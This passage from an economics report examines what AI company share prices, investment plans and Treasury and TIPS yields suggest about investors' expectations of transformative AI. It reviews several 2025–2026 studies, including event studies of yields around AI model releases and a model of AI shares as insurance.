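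The interest-rate model also implies that AI could have only a small effect on safe rates. With the authors' preferred level of risk aversion, the rate rises from 3.6% without AI to 3.8% in the moderate scenario and 4.2% in the singularity scenario. Uncertainty about when the jumps will come limits the increase. Treasury yields might rise even less, because faster growth would make US government debt easier to repay. The authors estimate that this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the increase.

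The equity premium rises from 0.4% to 1.0% in the singularity scenario. The rise of about 3 percentage points in the paper's abstract applies only in the limiting case where AI makes up the whole economy.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the 2.7-fold jump reflects only managers' beliefs, which can be wrong. Telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers turned out to need. Even without a bubble, companies may spend too much when each hopes to win the whole market. Wachter and Wachter test this by treating each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor. The implied jump then ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. In slides about the paper, they call their estimate an upper bound on the true gain if managers are too optimistic, although other simplifications, such as leaving out smaller AI companies, make it too low.

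The investment figures are good evidence that technology executives expect a lot from AI, but shareholders may not share their expectations. By this measure Oracle's managers were the most optimistic of the five, yet Oracle's shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years on 4 December 2026, according to The Straits Times.

### Insurance against losing out to AI

Investors might pay a lot for AI shares even if they think a sudden leap in AI is unlikely. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a singularity is a sudden leap in AI productivity that makes the economy richer but the typical investor poorer. Most of the gains go to founders and other private owners, whose stakes ordinary investors can't buy. Listed AI shares are the nearest substitute, so investors buy them as partial insurance, as a taxi driver might buy shares in a company developing self-driving cars.

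In the model's main example, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. An extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before. Dividends from AI shares also rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while those from other shares rise by only 20%. AI shares therefore pay the most when the household most needs the money. A 1% chance of a singularity next year adds about 10% to what the household would pay today for next year's AI dividends, but less than 4% to the amount for other dividends.

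These differences add up over many years. The resulting price-dividend ratios are:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

A yearly chance of 1%, or about 10% over a decade, is thus enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as others relative to their dividends. The risk of extinction reduces the premium because investors who die can't benefit from the insurance that AI shares provide. The paper also has a simpler formula, but it would give AI shares a ratio of about 76 in the third row. The formula assumes that AI dividends would also more than triple at every later singularity, which is impossible once AI companies pay most of the economy's dividends.

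AI agents wrote the paper, apart from a preface and most of an appendix by Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board. In the preface, Chen says the agents missed relevant papers, including Andrews and Farboodi's, and made minor mathematical mistakes, such as treating consumption after extinction as zero instead of undefined. He also says a result about when households would want to block AI development is wrong as written, which he blames on his own instructions. None of these errors affects the first three rows of the table.

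A bigger weakness is that the example's numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows whether a singularity would reduce the typical investor's consumption by 25%, and the results depend heavily on that figure. In a more extreme version, output rises tenfold but the household's consumption halves, and investors would pay any price for AI shares. The paper's main evidence is that the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. Faster growth in technology companies' profits could explain that without any demand for insurance. The paper offers no evidence from surveys or trading records that people buy AI shares as insurance.

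### Shares that cost too much

Each of these readings assumes that investors are paying roughly what they expect AI's future profits to be worth. But in an October 2025 Bank of America survey of fund managers, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, 54% said that AI shares were in a bubble and 38% said they were not. If some of those 54% owned AI shares anyway, perhaps hoping to sell before the fall, the price partly reflected guesses about other investors rather than beliefs about AI.

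By late 2026, investors had grown worried about how companies were financing their data centres and whether the spending would earn enough, AsiaOne reports. On 4 December, AI shares fell after a report that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets for the quarter.

Goldman's analysts pointed to the 1920s and the 1990s, when investors overpaid for future profits "even though the underlying innovations were real". They described two mistakes that lead to this. Investors may value every chip designer, AI lab and cloud company as a winner, although the companies can't all win the same customers. They may also assume that today's profits will last, but competition usually erodes them.

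Nvidia's price of 15 times its profits is a weaker reply to this than it may look, because those profits depend on the spending in question. About 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October came from data centres, so its income is largely its customers' capital expenditure. If those customers decided they had built too much, Nvidia's profits would fall quickly, and its price would turn out to have been high. Its profits show that other companies are spending on AI, but not yet that the spending is paying off. Lichtenberg noted in November 2025 that AI profits outside hardware were still limited.

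The overpricing argument is only as reliable as its estimate of what the shares ought to be worth. Goldman's baseline of $8 trillion assumes a ten-year productivity boom, not transformative AI. If investors saw a 90% chance of that baseline and a 10% chance that AI would be worth $118 trillion to shareholders, after discounting, the expected value would be $19 trillion, which is how much AI-related companies had risen in value. Anyone who uses Goldman's figures to call the shares overpriced is therefore also assuming that the chance of transformative AI is small, or that shareholders would gain little from it.

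## What bond yields show

Treasury bond yields can help test these readings of AI share prices. Real interest rates should rise if investors expect the whole economy to grow much faster, but need not change if they only expect AI companies to make large profits. When AI share prices are high and bond yields are ordinary, investors therefore seem to be betting on profits rather than much faster growth, unless something keeps yields low even when investors expect transformative AI.

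### Real yields in late 2026

Ten-year TIPS yielded 2.95% in early December 2026 (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). The 30-year yield reached 3.02% in August and was about 2.95% on 24 September (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). The 20-year yield was 2.48% in mid-May (*20Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*, 2026), but it usually lies between the other two, so it was probably closer to 3% by the end of the year. Long Treasury bonds last had real yields of 3% about 25 years ago.

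Roytburg reports that real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021. But roughly half of that rise came in 2022, before the AI boom, when the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to fight inflation. The 30-year real yield ended 2022 at 1.6% and averaged 2.58% in December 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026).

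Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, compared ordinary ten-year Treasuries with inflation-protected ones (TIPS) and found that most of the rise in yields between late February and late September 2026 was in real yields rather than expected inflation. Some people took this as a sign that investors expected strong growth. Fraser Jenkins (2026), in *An Invidious Choice?*, a note from the investment firm AllianceBernstein, thought it equally likely that investors had lost faith in governments' ability to control their deficits. Pension funds' demand for long bonds is also weakening.

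Monetary policy may also explain the rise in long-term yields. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh argued in August that financial conditions were not restrictive and that inflation had not clearly improved (Shah, 2026, *Jensen and Jackson Pave the Way*). Investors who expect the Fed to raise rates will want higher bond yields too. Fraser Jenkins doubted this explanation because long-term yields were so far above short-term ones. That argument had weakened by early December, when ten-year Treasuries yielded only 0.21 percentage points more than two-year ones (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*).

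Technology companies' borrowing for data centres could also have raised yields, and they would borrow for a profitable but ordinary technology as well.

### How much growth could these yields reflect?

Halperin told Roytburg that, as a rule of thumb, each percentage point of extra growth adds about one point to real rates. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have talked about growth of 5% or 10% a year. If growth is now 2% and the real rate is 3%, the rule gives a real rate of about 6% with 5% growth and 11% with 10% growth. Halperin expects effects of that size to "just swamp everything else".

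The 30-year yield has risen by about 1.4 percentage points since the end of 2022. If AI caused all of that rise, the rule implies that investors have raised their forecast of annual growth over the next 30 years by about the same amount. That would be a major productivity boom, but growth would still be far below 30% a year.

However, a modest chance of something extreme may not be obvious from an average. When the yield on a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years rises from 1.6% to 3%, its price falls by about a third. A one-third chance that a dollar will be worthless by then, because of either extinction or limitless abundance, would lower the price by the same amount. So 30-year yields don't rule out that investors see a substantial chance of transformative AI by the 2050s, though this calculation generously attributes the entire rise to AI.

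Ten-year yields are a better test of whether investors expect transformative AI soon. If investors saw a 50% chance that a dollar would be worthless within ten years, the price of a single-payment ten-year bond would halve and its yield would rise by about seven points. Yields have not risen nearly that much. A 10% chance would add only about one point, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of deficits and monetary policy.

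How to interpret today's yields also depends on the baseline. Chow and colleagues' model predicted a 30-year real rate of 2.8% without transformative AI, and yields have risen only to that level. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, instead used the productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s as a baseline, when output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years, up from 1.7%. Klein concluded that real rates are now lower than they would be if AI were going to produce another lasting boom.

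### What yields did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by measuring how yields changed around the 30 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI model releases described earlier. If investors learned something from each release about how fast AI was improving, and other news arrived at random, the average change should mostly reflect AI.

Treasury yields fell by an average of more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities between 30 trading days before an AI model's release and 30 trading days after it. TIPS yields fell too. The falls began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access. For example, the evaluation group METR received OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

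Ten basis points is a small move for the bond market. The ten-year real yield rose by 28 basis points between 6 and 13 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%* (2026). To test whether chance could explain the falls, Andrews and Farboodi measured the change in yields around random "placebo" dates, with as many in each year as there were real releases. They repeated this 5,000 times. The p-value is roughly the probability of a change at least as large as the real one if releases had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

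With so many maturities and two kinds of bond, a few results would look significant by luck. Andrews and Farboodi therefore calculated a single corrected p-value for each window. They did the same after splitting the releases by the change in Metaculus's AGI forecast:

| Releases | p-value, 15 trading days either side | p-value, 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
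| 17 where the forecast moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 where the forecast moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 |

Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward, and did not change significantly around the other 13. At least in the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more around releases that brought the forecast forward more.

The falls in yields remain when any one release is left out. This matters for GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, an event that could also have lowered yields. Yields still fall when any two or three releases are left out, though for some combinations the falls are no longer statistically significant. At long maturities, the falls around the 17 releases are also unusual compared with changes around Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences and inflation reports.

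The evidence is weaker for the longer window, partly because many releases came close together. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so an average trading day that year fell within about four of the 30-day windows. The regression has to divide each day's change in yields among all the nearby releases, and it assumes that every release has the same effect. A second test keeps the release dates but shifts the yield data forwards or backwards in time. It gives corrected p-values of 0.080 and 0.150 for all releases together.

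Oddly, yields also did not rise around the 13 releases when AGI seemed further away. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On a different Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will arrive before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around these releases and 1.3 points around the other 17.

### Less growth, or fewer extremes?

In the simplest model, falling yields mean that investors expect less growth or think extreme outcomes are less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average AI model release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or abundance) by 0.098 points. Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower yields, but yields should then fall more at longer maturities, and they found no clear sign of that.

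A change in the chance of extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because it would affect the prices of ordinary Treasuries and TIPS with the same maturity equally, and at long maturities ordinary Treasuries gained more. Investors may also have lowered their expectations of inflation.

Over all 30 releases, the estimates add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in yearly growth or 2.93 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Both are hard to believe. The first would cut ordinary growth of 2% to about 0.5%. The second would require investors to have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%, or almost 60% over 30 years, unless other news kept raising it between releases. A 2.9% yearly chance would account for more than the entire 30-year real yield, which was only 1.6% at the end of 2022.

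The first version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), took the simple model more literally. It covered only 2023 and 2024 and included releases by the Chinese lab DeepSeek. It found that yields fell by an average of more than 12 basis points, and inferred a drop of 0.132 points per release in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, or a drop half that size in growth if risk aversion is 2, as in the later version. It concluded that new models might have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effect on growth. The July 2026 version treats this as one of several possible explanations and says the data can't show which is right.

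### Why good news about AI might lower yields

One alternative is that AI enriches the owners of risky assets while people who buy safe bonds lose out. Workers who expect AI to push down their wages will want to save more, even if the economy is about to boom. This is the mechanism in Caleb Maresca's 2026 model, described earlier, in which growth rises to 11% and the safe rate falls almost to zero. According to the abstract, reprinted on Marginal Revolution, yields at every maturity fall only slightly, even if the economy adopts AI very quickly.

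*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gave the opposite answer. In its model, AI takes over all human work, and households receive the income from it in proportion to the capital they own when transformative AI arrives, so everyone races to accumulate capital. Bonds don't count towards a household's share, so lenders want a much higher interest rate to compensate. One-year rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the race. Two-year Treasuries paid 4.86% in early December 2026, far below that range even before subtracting inflation. Investors either do not hold the beliefs about timelines that the model assumes or do not respond to them in this way.

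The economist Ricardo Caballero has proposed another explanation, which Andrews and Farboodi summarise. Rich households save a larger share of their wealth than others do, and an AI boom makes them richer. Their extra savings lower interest rates, which helps keep AI shares expensive and investment high.

A third possibility is that AI makes US government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), point out that tax revenue rises with the size of the economy, while much government spending depends on how many people are retired or on what Congress decides to spend. Faster growth would therefore improve the government's finances, and investors would accept a lower yield on its bonds. This argument is the reverse of Fraser Jenkins's worry about deficits. It would fail if Congress used the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses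 of the late 1990s.

Some evidence goes against this third explanation. The cost of insuring against a US government default over five years showed no clear pattern around the releases. Around the 17 releases, yields on highly rated corporate bonds fell along with Treasury yields. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between the two should have widened, but it didn't. The test isn't conclusive, because AI news could also have made some of the companies safer.

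Growth through new or better products could also lower yields by giving people more reason to save. Nicholas Decker, whom Marginal Revolution quoted, concluded that falling interest rates could be a sign that AGI is coming.

### Open and closed models

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that whether bond yields rose or fell depended on how a lab released its model. The study covered 24 closed models, which labs keep on their own computers, and 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. TIPS yields fell by 7 to 10 points around closed releases and rose by 7 to 9 around open ones, though not all of these estimates were significant.

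When Björkegren combined the two groups, the average change was close to zero, which makes it much harder to argue that AI progress in general has lowered yields. He also found no consistent difference between releases that brought the AGI forecast forward and those that pushed it back, although Andrews and Farboodi's main result depends on that distinction. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, which mostly publish their models' weights, yields still fell around releases that brought the forecast forward, but the falls were less significant.

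If the difference between open and closed models is real, it fits best with explanations based on who gains from AI. Closed models may concentrate profits in a few companies, while open ones let many businesses share the benefits. Wider sharing would give ordinary savers more reason to expect higher incomes, and more companies a reason to borrow and invest. But the rise in yields around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend in some of Björkegren's tests, and the study covered only about two dozen releases of each kind.

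### Can expensive shares and modest yields both reflect transformative AI?

Chen's model of AI shares as insurance most directly explains how bond yields could be low even if investors were pricing in transformative AI. In its main example, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity doubles the relative price of AI shares and lowers the safe one-year rate by about 2.2 percentage points, because households want savings to fall back on. However, that chance is small, and the result depends on investors expecting most households to lose from AI.

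Maresca's 2026 model can explain modest bond yields but explains expensive shares less well. A safe rate near zero and an equity premium of 20% give a discount rate of about 20%. If dividends grew at 11% along with the economy, the price-dividend ratio would be about 11, compared with 94 for the S&P 500 in May 2026. AI companies' shares would be expensive only if their dividends grew much faster than the economy.

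Growth through new products could also produce both low interest rates and high stock valuations, since lower rates make future profits more valuable today. Companies would still have to avoid losing too much of those profits to competitors and governments.

Safer government debt could lower yields, but only enough to hide a moderate increase in expected growth. Under Halperin's rule, growth of 30% would add 28 percentage points to real rates, and no plausible improvement in the government's finances could offset that. Wachter and Wachter estimated the offset at less than half a percentage point.

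Caballero's explanation can account for high share prices alongside low interest rates without requiring most people to become poorer. But such a boom could occur if investors expected large profits from AI, even if they didn't believe it would transform the economy. If they did expect growth of 30% a year, rates would stay low only if the rich saved enough to outweigh everyone else's wish to spend more now. That is much harder to imagine than it would be with growth of 4%.
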